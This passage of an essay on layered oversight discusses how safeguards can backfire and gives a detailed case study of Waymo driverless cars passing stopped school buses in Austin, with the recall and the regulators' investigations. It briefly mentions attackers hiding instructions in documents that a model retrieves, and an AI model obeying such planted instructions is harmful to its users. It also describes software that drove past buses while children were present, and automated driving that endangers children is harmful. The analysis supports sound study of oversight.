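A safeguard adds complexity and may itself cause an accident. In 1966, a metal plate added to a reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Adding guards also adds people who could help a thief. Kasneci and Kasneci give a comparable example from AI, in which letting a model look up documents can make its answers more accurate, but an attacker can hide instructions in those documents.

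Reviewers may also take less care when they rely on one another to catch errors. Suppose the insurer's reviewer misses 20% of errors when working alone. The insurer adds a second reviewer, both become less careful, and each now misses 45%. Even if their misses are independent, the two together miss just over 20%, so the insurer is paying for a second reviewer without catching more errors.

Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risk. Suppose two checks reduce the share of errors that get through from 20% to 12%, and the insurer responds by letting its system decide more difficult claims. If the number of errors doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, the number that get through rises from 2,000 to 2,400.

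Sagan's argument shows that these things can happen, but not that they usually do. The figures for the insurer are invented, and in practice the effects could be much smaller. But the effects can be hard to notice, because the organisation can truthfully report that it has added a safeguard.

The cost and delay of adding a layer are more predictable. The insurer's ten reviewers catch 30% of the errors and leave 7,000. A second team that worked just as quickly would take another 13,200 hours. It would correct 2,100 more decisions, at about six hours each, if its misses were independent of the first team's, and 1,050, at about thirteen hours each, if the correlation were 0.5. If each team also wrongly stopped 1% of the correct decisions, independently of the other, the number of valid claims held up would rise from 4,900 to about 9,750. Much of this delay would fall on customers who need the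 money for a car repair.

### Layers that differ

Most of Sagan's examples involve adding more of the same kind of protection. Supporters of layered oversight can reply that a new layer should bring different evidence, incentives or powers, so the insurer should not hire a second team to read the same files under the same time pressure.

The insurer could spend 1,000 hours re-deciding 1,000 claims from each customer group, working from the original documents and using reviewers whose pay does not depend on the result. If this led engineers to a fault behind half of the minority group's errors, fixing it would prevent 750 wrong decisions a year. The insurer could also call a few hundred customers, including some who gave up on the claim form and so never appeared in its files. Neither measure would help if managers ignored the findings, so the insurer also needs someone outside the company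 with the power to demand an answer.

Findings also have to reach the people who can use them, but sharing them can make the layers' errors correlated, which separate layers are supposed to avoid. An auditor who begins with the monitoring team's conclusions may adopt its assumptions. The best solution is for each layer to form its own judgement before comparing results, as in the Swedish study where radiologists read scans before seeing the AI's result. Gaube and colleagues recommend giving each overseer explicit tasks and clear goals, which makes it harder for people to leave a problem to one another. Another layer still takes resources, and an organisation can decide whether it is worth having by asking which failures it would catch that the existing layers miss.

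### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several US cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company made the calculation itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and identified them so that others could repeat the work.

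These figures count only crashes, so they don't include cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Texas law requires drivers to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down and then drove on.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, explains the cause. Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars from holding up buses. A new version, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes treated one of its cars waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car moved on to get out of the way.

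On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. A media report of the incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had no other incident on file, but it thought there had probably been more because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

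FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school district to check its bus footage. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymo. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the cameras had recorded 12 Waymo violations by October, and that the district had been sending the company tickets. The district had mailed more than 6,700 tickets in total since August, so nobody was likely to notice the pattern until they looked for Waymo's cars.

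Waymo's own monitoring had also found the problem. It detected an incident on 22 September, and in October engineers investigating a rise in such incidents identified the cause. On 29 October the district wrote to demand action, and the next day a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The engineers had already been working on the fix, so it is unclear whether outside pressure sped it up.

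Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. In a letter of 20 November, the school district counted 19 violations (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on. Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that new software was in place. The last of these five was on 14 November, before every car had the new software, so they do not show that the fix failed. Waymo's recall report links only 12 tickets to the fault, so some of the 19 violations may have had another cause.

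The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. The district had the evidence but could not make the company stop. NHTSA had more power. Topka, the head of its defects office, wrote to Waymo on 24 November, cited the district's letter and asked whether the company planned a recall. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 cars. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change them, but it put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave the regulator a stated remedy to assess.

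Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also responded to parents' worries by saying its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That figure may be right, but it doesn't show how often the cars passed school buses.

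The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gives 23. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) notes that human drivers committed the vast majority of such violations in Austin, but a fair comparison of the two rates would require knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

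At least one of the later violations happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin, and its software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The human check turned a correct stop into a violation, one of the ways Sagan thought a safeguard could backfire.

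In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry has not concluded.

The case supports combining different layers of oversight. A public report alerted the regulator and the school district. The district's cameras provided evidence that Waymo did not control, Waymo's engineers could trace the fault in the software, and NHTSA could press for a recall. Each finding reached someone who could take the next step. But Waymo's monitoring found the original fault without the district's count, so the outside layers may have added little to that discovery. They mattered more later, when Waymo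 said its cars had improved but the cameras kept recording violations.

Even with all these layers, it is hard to tell whether the problem is over. Waymo says it has received no tickets for passing school buses since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's public filing withholds the total number of incidents as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate whether the cars now pass school buses less often.
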